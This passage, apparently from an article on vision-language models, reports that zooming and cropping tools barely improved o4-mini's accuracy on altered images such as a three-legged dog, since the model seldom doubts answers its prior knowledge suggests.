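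Zooming helps much less when the model's prior knowledge already suggests an answer. Tools raised o4-mini's accuracy on Vo and colleagues' altered pictures only from 23.18 to 25.08 percent, and it used them on fewer than a third of the questions. It did better on questions where it used the tools for longer, and removing the background had helped every model in the main experiment, so a well-chosen crop might have corrected more of its mistakes. Santelmo and colleagues found that access to tools sometimes lowered accuracy. A model needs some sign of an error before it will look again, and it has little sign of one after counting four legs on a three-legged dog.
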